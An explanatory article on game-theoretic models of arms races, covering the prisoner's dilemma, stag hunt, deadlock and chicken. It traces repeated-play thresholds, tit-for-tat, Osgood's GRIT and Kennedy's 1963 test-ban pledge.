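# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Deadlock as Models of Arms Competition

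## Arming as a choice between two actions

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock are simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars of international relations use them to describe arms competition, including competition over battleships, nuclear missiles and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. In each model, two rivals decide whether to arm, and both may end up doing so. The models differ in how the rivals rank the possible results, and therefore in whether either rival would benefit from an agreement not to arm.

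In all three games, no authority stands above the two states to make them keep their word. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of such an authority, not disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that a state cannot hand final control over its conduct to a higher authority, so it cannot guarantee its promises, and the possibility of a breach can prevent a bargain that would leave everyone better off. Oye adds that governments often manage to bind themselves anyway. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, warns that policies that reward everyone when others cooperate may bring disaster when they do not.

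### Four outcomes and their payoffs

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build a new long-range missile without knowing what the other has decided. A state defects if it builds the missile and cooperates if it doesn't; neither term implies praise or blame. With two actions available to each state, there are four possible outcomes. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, T (temptation) is a state's payoff for arming alone, R (reward) is its payoff for mutual restraint, P (punishment) is its payoff for mutual arming, and S (sucker) is its payoff for holding back while its rival arms.

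| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **A arms** | T, S | P, P |

The letter before the comma is A's payoff and the letter after it is B's. A payoff measures how much a state's leaders want an outcome, for any reason, such as safety, money, prestige or conquest. The table simplifies by treating each state as a single player. Oye points out that real governments have factions and bureaucracies, and that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist the cancellation of a weapon.

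The table also assumes that both sides agree on what "holding back" means, which has to be settled for each case. In Oye's example, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed markedly about what counted as defection from the terms of détente, the relaxation of tension between them in the 1970s. The same two states may also rank the outcomes differently for a cap on missile numbers than for a ban on missile tests. A game therefore describes one proposed limit between particular parties, and a rivalry may contain several games.

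Ordinal payoffs, which rank the outcomes from best to worst, are enough to define the three games. Cardinal payoffs also show how far apart the outcomes are, but Oye notes that only the order affects the argument if the two sides play once. The argument also does not require comparing A's payoffs with B's, since each side considers only its own ranking.

An action is dominant if it is better for a player whatever the other player does. Arming is dominant for A if T is greater than R in the left column of the table and P is greater than S in the right. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither side gains by changing its own action alone. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes it as a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. A cell is an equilibrium if A would not gain by switching rows while B stays put and B would not gain by switching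 columns while A stays put, though the result may still be poor for both.

### Three rankings and their equilibria

Here are the three games side by side, with 4 for a side's best outcome and 1 for its worst.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, best to worst | T, R, P, S | R, T, P, S | T, P, R, S |
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 (equilibrium) | 2, 2 |
| A arms alone | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
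| B arms alone | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Both arm | 2, 2 (equilibrium) | 2, 2 (equilibrium) | 3, 3 (equilibrium) |

In all three rankings, arming alone beats mutual arming, which beats holding back alone. The rankings differ only in the position of mutual restraint, which is first in the stag hunt, second in the prisoner's dilemma and third in deadlock.

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 as evidence that such rankings are not entirely an analyst's invention. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered railways that Britain and Russia might build to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages might cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position.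 Nicholson concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis. Without knowing how Nicholson ranked that outcome, a reader cannot tell which of the three games he thought Britain was playing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better to arm whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or arms (2 rather than 1). Arming is therefore dominant for A and, since the game is symmetric, for B. Mutual arming is the only equilibrium, because in every other outcome at least one side is holding back and would gain by arming. Both sides end up with their third choice, although mutual restraint would have given both their second. Jervis observes that this game contains both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. The offensive incentive is the preference for T over R, the wish to be armed against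 an unarmed rival. The defensive incentive is the preference for P over S, the wish not to be caught unarmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs.

In the stag hunt, states have no offensive incentive to arm but still have a defensive one. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too, because 4 beats 3; if B arms, A prefers to arm, because 2 beats 1. Neither action is dominant, and each state does best by matching its rival. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, since a state that armed would fall from 4 to 3. Mutual arming remains one, since a state that disarmed would fall from 2 to 1. Neither outcome in which only one state arms is an equilibrium, because the armed state would gain by disarming and the unarmed state would gain by arming.

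In the stag hunt, each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Jervis describes how doubt can reinforce itself, since a player who voices suspicion makes the others more likely to defect, which makes it more reasonable for him to defect too. A state's trust threshold, the level of confidence at which restraint becomes the better choice, depends on cardinal payoffs.

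In deadlock, arming is again dominant. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by arming and 2 by holding back; if the rival arms, it gets 3 by arming and 1 by holding back. Mutual arming is therefore the only equilibrium, and this time both sides prefer it to mutual restraint. Oye uses the word "deadlock" more broadly, for any game in which at least one side has that preference.

A state has the same reason to arm in deadlock as in the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, arming is the better choice whatever the other state does, because T beats R and P beats S. The games differ only in whether mutual restraint (R) beats mutual arming (P), and no state can choose between those two outcomes alone, because moving from mutual arming to mutual restraint requires both states to change their action.

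Real rivals may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose A has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the stag hunt. B would hold back if A did, but B knows that arming is dominant for A, so B arms too. A's wish to exploit B's restraint is therefore enough to make both arm, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a version of the prisoner's dilemma that requires more knowledge, since B has to know A's ranking and that A is rational.

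### Two prisoners and a party of hunters

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game that became the prisoner's dilemma for an experiment in January 1950. They worked at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy scientifically, and they wanted to know whether people would settle on a Nash equilibrium. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes the experiment. The same two people played a hundred rounds for pennies and could communicate only through their moves. They were Armen Alchian and John Williams, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners’ Dilemma*.

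Mutual defection paid the two players nothing and half a cent per round, respectively, while mutual cooperation paid them half a cent and one cent. Over a hundred rounds, they would have earned nothing and 50 cents from equilibrium play, or 50 cents and a dollar from unbroken cooperation. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, more than the equilibrium prediction but less than they would have earned by always cooperating.

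Flood and Dresher read this as evidence against the view that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. John Nash, whose equilibrium concept the experiment tested, objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each can respond to what the other has already done. Flood and Dresher published the objection but kept their interpretation. Nash's point matters for arms competition because rivals usually face each other year after year, and a breach by one may make the other less willing to cooperate later.

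Albert Tucker devised the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. His unpublished handout, which Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". In Oye's version, the authorities can convict two suspects only on a minor charge unless one of them talks. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, he goes free and his partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence. Each is better off talking whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first appearance in print of the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though Tucker often gets credit for coining it.

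The stag hunt is two centuries older than the prisoner's dilemma. In his discourse on the origin of inequality, Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined early humans who could catch a deer only if each kept to his post, and a hunter who ran after a passing hare, so that his companions lost the deer. Rousseau used the story to illustrate how people without lasting obligations could cooperate for a present interest. Oye remarks that later writers reversed its use. Kenneth Waltz, in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), used it to illustrate why states under anarchy fail to realise the interests they share. The game supports both readings because it has two equilibria, one in which the hunters catch the stag and one in which they all chase hares.

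Jervis then applied the hunt to armaments. Catching the stag stands for cooperation and disarmament. Chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts stands for keeping a high level of arms while other states are disarmed. Everyone chasing rabbits stands for arms competition with a high risk of war. A hunter who stays at his post while the others chase rabbits stands for a disarmed state among armed ones.

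Deadlock has no comparable story. Oye explains that game theorists have given it little attention because conflict follows so directly from the players' ranking of outcomes. They have also neglected its opposite, harmony, in which nobody has a reason to defect. They have studied chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players, a good deal.

### What an agreement could achieve

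John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*. The term means that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond in kind, and the resulting spiral can leave every side no better off, even if none of them wanted to attack.

More than one game can explain that spiral. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare treat it as a prisoner's dilemma and give the Cold War as the example, with building weapons as the best strategy for both superpowers. Jervis also analyses it as a stag hunt, in which fear alone can start it, even if neither side wants an advantage. Oye uses the same superpowers to illustrate deadlock, arguing that conflict was inevitable if both preferred arms racing to arms control. The number of missiles they built is consistent with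 all of these accounts.

The prospects for a treaty, however, differ among the three games. In deadlock, neither government has a reason to sign an agreement to hold back, because it would move both sides from their second choice to their third. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would gain by signing, but the agreement would be fragile from the start because each would gain more by breaking it, whether or not the other complied, and no authority exists to stop them. In the stag hunt, the agreement gives both sides their first choice and a state that broke it would hurt itself, so it lasts as long as each expects the other to comply. An observer who knows only that two states are arming cannot tell which of these agreements they could reach.

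## How the three games fit among all two-by-two games

There are 78 different games with two players, two actions each and no ties in either player's ranking of the outcomes. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified all of them, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, in *A Taxonomy of 2 × 2 Games* (1966). The full set shows which other games might describe an arms competition, and how small a change in preferences turns one game into another.

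### Counting and classifying the games

A player can rank four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Any of A's rankings can occur with any of B's, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Swapping the two rows, the two columns or both changes only the layout, so each game appears in four tables, and there are 576 ÷ 4 = 144 games. In 12 of them, swapping the players changes nothing. The other 132 form 66 pairs, and the two members of a pair are the same game with the players' roles reversed. Counting each pair once gives 12 + 66 = 78 games.

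Rapoport and Guyer sorted the games by their "natural outcome", the result that a few simple rules would produce. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), which extends their scheme to games with ties, sets out the rules in order. If both players have a dominant action, both take it. If only one player has one, that player takes it and the other makes the best reply. If neither has one, but a single outcome is Pareto efficient (no other outcome would be better for both), they reach that outcome. In the remaining games, each player takes the maximin action, the one whose worst result is least bad.

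They then considered how stable the natural outcome was and arrived at ten categories. The prisoner's dilemma has a category to itself because it is the only game in which both players have a dominant action but would both prefer another outcome to the resulting equilibrium. Deadlock is "strongly stable" because neither side can improve on the result by changing its action or threatening to, even though neither gets its favourite outcome.

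By these rules, the stag hunt is one of the "absolutely stable" or "no conflict" games. Neither player has a dominant action and only one outcome is efficient, so the natural outcome is mutual restraint. The label is odd for a game that scholars use to explain arms races, and it depends on the order of the rules. A state that followed the maximin rule would arm, because the worst it can get by arming is 2 and the worst it can get by holding back is 1. If Rapoport and Guyer had put that rule ahead of efficiency, the natural outcome would have been mutual arming. Political scientists saw the game's importance before game theorists did. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, reports that most game theorists had either never heard of the stag hunt or dismissed it as trivial, since one equilibrium is ideal for both players.

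### One swap from the prisoner's dilemma

Goforth and Robinson arranged the games in a "periodic table", in which swapping two adjacent ranks turns a game into its neighbour. If the same ranks are swapped for both players, the prisoner's dilemma has three neighbours.

| Exchange | New ranking, best to worst | Game |
|---|---|---|
| None | T, R, P, S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Top two | R, T, P, S | Stag hunt |
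| Middle two | T, P, R, S | Deadlock |
| Bottom two | T, R, S, P | Chicken |

To decide which game fits a proposed limit on missiles, an analyst therefore has to know how each state compares three pairs of outcomes. A state has stag hunt preferences if it would rather neither side had the missile than be the only one to have it. It has deadlock preferences if it would rather both sides had the missile than neither. It has chicken preferences if it would rather only its rival had the missile than both.

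An analyst who gets any one of these comparisons wrong will model the situation as the wrong game. In O'Neill's example from the study of nuclear deterrence, Frank Zagare derived a prisoner's dilemma from a set of axioms about mutual deterrence, but Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour disputed his assumptions and arrived at chicken.

States may also be indifferent between two outcomes. Allowing for ties raises the number of games from 78 to 726, according to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*. If both sides are indifferent between mutual restraint and mutual arming, their game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. Their interests are then completely opposed, since any change that moves one side up its ranking moves the other down. Neither side gains from an agreement to hold back.

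### Chicken and harmony

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. Each most wants to drive on while the other swerves. In Oye's ranking, the next best result is for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and the worst is a collision. As an arms example, suppose two nuclear states can each set their missiles to launch on a radar warning, without a human decision. A state that did this alone could frighten its rival into concessions. If both did it, a single false alarm could destroy them both, so each would rather make the concessions than have both sides' missiles on automatic launch.

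Neither side has a dominant action. If B holds back, A prefers to arm (4 rather than 3), but if B arms, A prefers to hold back (2 rather than 1). Each side does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the two equilibria are the outcomes in which one side arms alone. The maximin rule leads both to hold back, but this outcome is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by arming. Rapoport and Guyer called such games "preemption games".

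In 1957, Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare called chicken. O'Neill credits the two-by-two game to Rapoport in 1965. Russell and Rapoport were both peace activists, and O'Neill rejects the common belief that early nuclear planners had reasoned from the game's payoff table.

Chicken fits short crises better than long races, mainly because its worst outcome is mutual defection. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* presents the four cells as the status quo, a win for A, a win for B and conflict. In a nuclear crisis, mutual defection means conflict, which may well be worse than giving way. But in an arms race, it means only that both states have the weapon. This is expensive and may be dangerous, but states have lived with it for decades, and a government will often prefer it to being unarmed against an armed rival.

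A driver in Chicken who misjudges the other has no chance to correct the mistake, whereas a state that discovers its rival's missile programme can often start its own before the rival finishes. Repeated play suits an arms race but fits crises badly. O'Neill points out that the issues differ from one crisis to the next, officials change, and nobody can carry out the ultimate threat twice.

In harmony, as Oye defines it, a state prefers holding back alone to arming alone. Suppose two neighbours each have a stock of old gas shells that leak, cost money to guard and have no military use. Each would most like both stocks destroyed, but would rather destroy its own alone than be the only one left with shells. The ranking is R, S, T, P, so destroying the shells is the dominant strategy, and both states will do it without a treaty. If they signed one anyway, an observer might wrongly credit it with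 the destruction. Oye relays the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's advice to consider harmony before asking how states overcame the temptation to defect.

### Crises between unequal sides

Of the 78 games, 66 are asymmetric. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing used some of these, along with symmetric games such as chicken, in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), a study of bargaining in international crises. According to *The Deterrence Project*, they tested their theories against sixteen case studies. In a crisis, cooperating means yielding and defecting means standing firm.

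Two of their asymmetric structures are "called bluff" and "bully". In called bluff, A has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of chicken. The name bully usually refers to a game in which A has the preferences of deadlock and B those of chicken.

| | Called bluff | Bully |
|---|---|---|
| A's ranking | T, R, P, S | T, P, R, S |
| B's ranking | T, R, S, P | T, R, S, P |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
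| A alone stands firm | 4, 2 (equilibrium) | 4, 2 (equilibrium) |
| B alone stands firm | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Both stand firm | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |

In both called bluff and bully, standing firm is dominant for A, and B gives way because it fears a fight more than defeat. An observer would see the same crisis with the same winner, but the games differ in what B could achieve with a threat. If A believed that B would stand firm unless A compromised, A would prefer to compromise in called bluff, where its payoff is 3 for compromise and 2 for a fight. In bully those payoffs are reversed, so A would prefer to fight. Rapoport and Guyer call a game like called bluff "threat-vulnerable". But carrying out the threat would give B its own worst outcome, so A may not believe it.

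In *The Game Theory of International Politics*, Snidal (1985) considers Snyder and Diesing's use of games appropriate but descriptive. The two used payoff tables to depict the structure of a crisis, but were mainly interested in how governments bargain and make decisions.

### What a two-by-two table leaves out

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, contends that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of the international conflicts scholars use them to explain. Those scholars had used the two games to argue that anarchy, rather than aggressive governments, causes much international conflict. If the games are poor models, that argument loses much of its support.

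The effect of the order of moves depends on the game. Suppose B sees A's choice before making its own. In the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, nothing changes, because B arms whatever it sees, and so A arms as well. In the stag hunt, A can hold back, knowing that B will then prefer to hold back too, which removes the fear that might have led both to arm. In chicken, A arms, and B's best reply is to hold back. Real arms programmes fall between simultaneous and sequential moves, since a state usually sees part of its rival's work after a delay.

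Some theorists tried to fit such a sequence into a single two-by-two game by assuming that each side would cooperate if the other did. Wagner objected that this assumption removes the players' opportunity to cheat. Snidal finds the criticism useful but thinks Wagner makes a similar error in his own sequential game. Snidal prefers to repeat the simple game over many rounds, which avoids assuming that a state can predict its rival's conduct or recover from it before suffering the consequences.

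Arms levels also vary by degree, and a government is more likely to choose between 500 and 600 missiles than between some and none. O'Neill describes models by Brams and Kilgour in which each side chooses how far to cooperate and may then retaliate. More realistic models are also more complex. Austin Williams, a mathematics student at Portland State University, calculated that giving each player one more action raises the number of strictly ranked games from 78 to nearly two billion.

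Governments are often unsure what their rivals want or believe. In one of O'Neill's own models, each superpower knows that nuclear superiority is militarily useless and that its rival understands this, but is not sure the rival knows they agree. Under some combinations of beliefs, both build weapons they know are useless. A ranking of four outcomes cannot represent this doubt about what the other side believes.

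Treating a state as a single player causes a different difficulty. Suppose that three equally powerful factions in a government all rank S last. From best to worst, the army ranks the other outcomes T, R, P, the foreign ministry ranks them R, P, T, and the arms industry ranks them P, T, R. One majority then prefers T to R, another prefers R to P, and a third prefers P to T. The government has no consistent ranking, so none of the games describes it. Snidal concedes that the problem of combining such preferences into a "national interest" is far from resolved. Game theorists can instead treat each faction as a player. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator proposed a game whose six players were the governments, electorates and military-industrial complexes of the United States and the Soviet Union. The two complexes could not collude directly but knew how to advance their common goals.

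Snidal defends game theory by distinguishing models from metaphors. A metaphor corresponds only loosely to the world, and mathematics does not make the correspondence any tighter. His example is Paul Smoker's comparison of arms rivalry to the motion of springs, which was mathematically sophisticated but unproductive. A modeller has to say what each term stands for and keep the assumptions consistent with the conclusions, and may then reach unexpected conclusions. If the model omits something important, Snidal wants scholars to refine it rather than excuse the omission with the phrase "other things being equal". He also holds that successful prediction is not enough, and that scholars who want to explain what states do must examine how rational states are.

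Jervis's objections in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988) concern where the payoffs come from, so more complicated games would not answer them. He complains that scholars take preferences as given, without asking how often prisoner's dilemmas occur or how preferences form and change. Technology can change preferences, and he notes that American attitudes to anti-satellite weapons shifted as satellites acquired offensive military uses. He also finds the concepts of "cooperation" and "defection" problematic.

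Scholars disagree about whether the failure of détente was inevitable or the result of mistakes. Jervis observes that many of their arguments depend on whether relaxed tensions would have been better for both superpowers than intense competition. In the games' terms, they disagree about whether R was above P for both sides, and only evidence about what Washington and Moscow wanted can settle that.

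## Prisoner's dilemma and repeated play in US–Soviet arms control

### Three preferences and a missing enforcer

The prisoner's dilemma became a common model of the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), Fearon traces this use to the growth of game theory after the Second World War and adds that theorists used the repeated game to represent the possibility of an arms control agreement. Suppose again that each side must choose whether to deploy a new long-range missile.

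This is a prisoner's dilemma only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual deployment (R over P). In his *American University Commencement* address of June 1963, President Kennedy claimed that they did. He described a cycle in which "new weapons beget counter-weapons" and said that halting it would serve Soviet interests as well as American ones. He conceded that no treaty could give absolute security against deception, but said that a good one would be much less risky than an uncontrolled arms race. Kennedy was trying to win support for a treaty, so the speech is weak evidence of what his government privately preferred, and even weaker evidence of what the Soviet government preferred.

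Each government must also prefer mutual deployment to being the only one without the missile (P over S). Few people dispute this. George Downs and David Rocke point out in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that this is the only preference an arms race requires.

The most doubtful premise is that each government preferred deploying alone to mutual restraint (T over R). Each denied wanting that advantage but suspected the other of wanting it. Kennedy said in the same speech that the United States would never start a war, and complained about a Soviet text on military strategy that accused American "imperialist circles" of preparing wars of conquest. If both denials were true, the game was a stag hunt. If only one was true, both sides would still have armed, with the truthful side doing so out of fear.

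If all three premises hold and nobody can enforce an agreement, both superpowers deploy the missile. Yet they signed treaties limiting nuclear tests and missile defences. Theorists who kept the prisoner's dilemma as their model attributed these treaties to the superpowers facing the same choice repeatedly.

### How much the future has to matter

Oye sets three requirements for treating a rivalry as a repeated game. The states must expect to go on dealing with each other, one round must not greatly change the payoffs of later rounds, and governments must care enough about the future. He considers the requirement of stable payoffs the restrictive one. A surprise attack violates it because the payoffs are very different afterwards. Annual military budgets come much closer to meeting it, since this year's spending leaves next year's options roughly unchanged.

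Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose each side holds back until the other arms, and then arms in every later round. A government that keeps to this arrangement gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A government that cheats gets T once and P from then on, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

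δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one will not arm, even though arming would be its dominant action in a single round. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.25.

This calculation assumes that the rival discovers the cheating after one round. If the cheating stays hidden for n rounds, the cheater receives T in each of them and P afterwards. By the same algebra, δⁿ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 here.

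| Rounds before the rival retaliates (n) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Slow retaliation has the same effect as slow detection. If a government learns of a new missile at once but needs four years to build its own, its rival still has a four-year advantage.

Oye notes that δ can reflect both impatience and the chance that the game will end or change. If a government values next year at 95 per cent of this year and sees a 90 per cent chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form, its δ is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. It will keep an agreement if the other side would retaliate within four years, because 0.855⁴ is about 0.53, but not if retaliation would take five, because 0.855⁵ is about 0.46. Oye expects leaders in their last term to discount the future more heavily than leaders running for re-election.

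Repeated play does not sustain cooperation if both sides know which round is the last. Suppose the game ends after round ten. In round ten neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both arm. In round nine, both know that the other will arm in round ten whatever happens, so restraint earns no reward and both arm then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thinks this matters little in international relations, because governments rarely know when their last round will come. The RAND experiment suggests that people may not reason this way either.

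A high δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If a government expects its rival to arm in every round, its best reply is to do the same. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each government must choose at the outset between conditional restraint and arming in every round. Over the whole game, each gets 30 if both choose conditional restraint and 10 if both always arm. If only one always arms, it gets 14 and the other gets 9. The payoffs now rank R > T > P > S, as in the stag hunt. Even if each round is a prisoner's dilemma, the choice of a long-term policy may therefore depend on what each government expects of the other.

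### Tit-for-tat and its mistakes

Arming for ever after a single breach is a drastic punishment, and a government that had misread the evidence could never undo it. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He had invited game theorists and others to submit programs for a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, had the highest total score and won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew the result of the first.

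Tit-for-tat is a milder punishment than permanent retaliation, so states must be more patient for it to deter arming. Against it, a state can arm in one round, accept the worst payoff in the next and then return to mutual restraint. This is unprofitable if R + δR is at least T + δS, so δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S). With Axelrod's payoffs that is 2/3, compared with 0.5 when the punishment is permanent.

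Tit-for-tat also works badly when there are errors. Suppose both sides use it and A mistakes a civilian rocket test in B for a missile test. A arms in the next round, B copies A in the round after that, and then A copies B. They take turns arming alone, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Another error can restore cooperation or leave both of them arming. If each side's moves sometimes go wrong, however rarely, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, and each side will average 2.25. A government can reduce the damage by occasionally overlooking an apparent breach, but a rival that notices this may cheat more often.

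Governments may also find reciprocity hard to carry out. Oye observes that a fixed policy may win domestic support more easily than one that changes with the rival's conduct.

### Moving first

If two governments that use tit-for-tat begin by arming, they will keep arming, because each copies the other. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). In GRIT, as described in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023), one side takes a conciliatory step large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It then invites the rival to take a step of its own choosing, because a hostile government would probably see a specific demand as excessive.

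The Portland magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces Osgood's rules for GRIT. A government should publicly announce each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy, and vary the field and place of its actions. It should take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. It should persist for a long time even if the rival does nothing, which makes GRIT more forgiving than tit-for-tat, where a government returns to arming after one unanswered gesture. Osgood still wanted a government to meet a hostile move with a measured response, so that the rival would not mistake conciliation for weakness.

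Downs and Rocke studied such gestures as tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence another's policy through its actions instead of diplomatic exchanges. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for temporarily halving US nuclear forces. The United States would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, put half its bombers in storage and pile twenty metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent.

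Whether such a gesture is wise depends on how the rival decides what to build, which the government making the gesture does not know. Downs and Rocke explored this by simulating two states that choose how much to add to their arsenals each turn. A state's most profitable increase is the same whatever the other state does, and both states start from that increase. The rival may reciprocate fully, reciprocate cautiously, or continue its build-up regardless, a strategy they call "Deadlock".

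Suppose that A and B have each been adding 100 missiles a year, and then A adds only 60. Under the rules of the simulation, B adds 60 the following year if it fully reciprocates, 80 if it is cautious (halfway between A's last increase and its own), and 100 if it ignores A's restraint. If A's estimate of B's increase can be off by up to 20 missiles either way, an estimate of 80 is consistent with all three responses. A might then abandon a policy that was working or continue one that was not.

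Downs and Rocke estimated how seven strategies for A would perform against each of these rivals, then found the best one for every combination of probabilities that A might assign to the rivals. They also built a bias into the simulation, based on psychological research into how people misjudge each other's conduct. They say that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible and that a smaller one would be historically naive.

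### Kennedy's testing pledge

The superpowers had already tried informal restraint in nuclear testing. According to a Hoover Institution account of American arms control, both observed a moratorium from 1958 until late summer 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended it with a series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. He looks to have yielded to the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He could also have thought that Soviet warheads were inferior and preferred testing by both sides to a freeze, which would make the game a deadlock, or he may have feared that the Americans were about to resume testing.

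In his June 1963 speech, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. The pledge did not cover underground tests, although Bunn describes it as a halt to all testing. It resembled the opening move of tit-for-tat, with the condition stated publicly. It also carried little risk, because an atmospheric test is hard to hide and a Soviet one would have immediately released the United States from its promise.

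According to Bunn, the Soviet Union stopped jamming foreign radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, printed the full text in its main newspapers and paused its own tests without announcing it. Clinton St. Quarterly adds that Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. Negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. The next day, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. In the following months, both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe. They consulted informally about these steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev spoke of a "policy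 of reciprocal example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment". According to Clinton St. Quarterly, he thought it stalled that autumn because hopes in the West were too high for the administration, West Germany was objecting and an election was approaching. Soviet leaders had also begun to offer initiatives, which put pressure on Washington to respond. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn objects that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson.

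As a test of reciprocity, the experiment had no control group, and some of the apparent responses were already under way. Kennedy announced in the speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had agreed to hold talks on a test ban. He also mentioned a proposed direct line between Washington and Moscow, so the hotline agreement of the same month was not simply a reply to his pledge. Clinton St. Quarterly, which admired the initiative, concedes that neither side gave up anything that would limit its future options.

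It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until many years later and said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy could have read the book without telling Bundy. But if Bundy was right that nothing further was planned, the administration was not carrying out Osgood's programme, which required a long series of steps.

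The test ban also made cheating less tempting than the standard payoffs suggest. It allowed underground tests, so both sides could keep developing warheads. If testing in the atmosphere while the other side abstained was worth only 3.5, against 3 for mutual restraint, the threshold for δ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Atmospheric tests were also politically damaging. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes how fear of strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that was found in milk, gave opponents of testing an effective issue, and how quickly their support faded once the treaty was signed. If the political damage outweighed the military value of testing alone, T was below R and neither government needed the threat of retaliation to keep it from cheating.

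### Missile defences and multiple warheads

Of the two main weapons in the next round of the arms race, the superpowers limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, but failed to limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted each side to two small defensive sites. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put any number of warheads on each missile.

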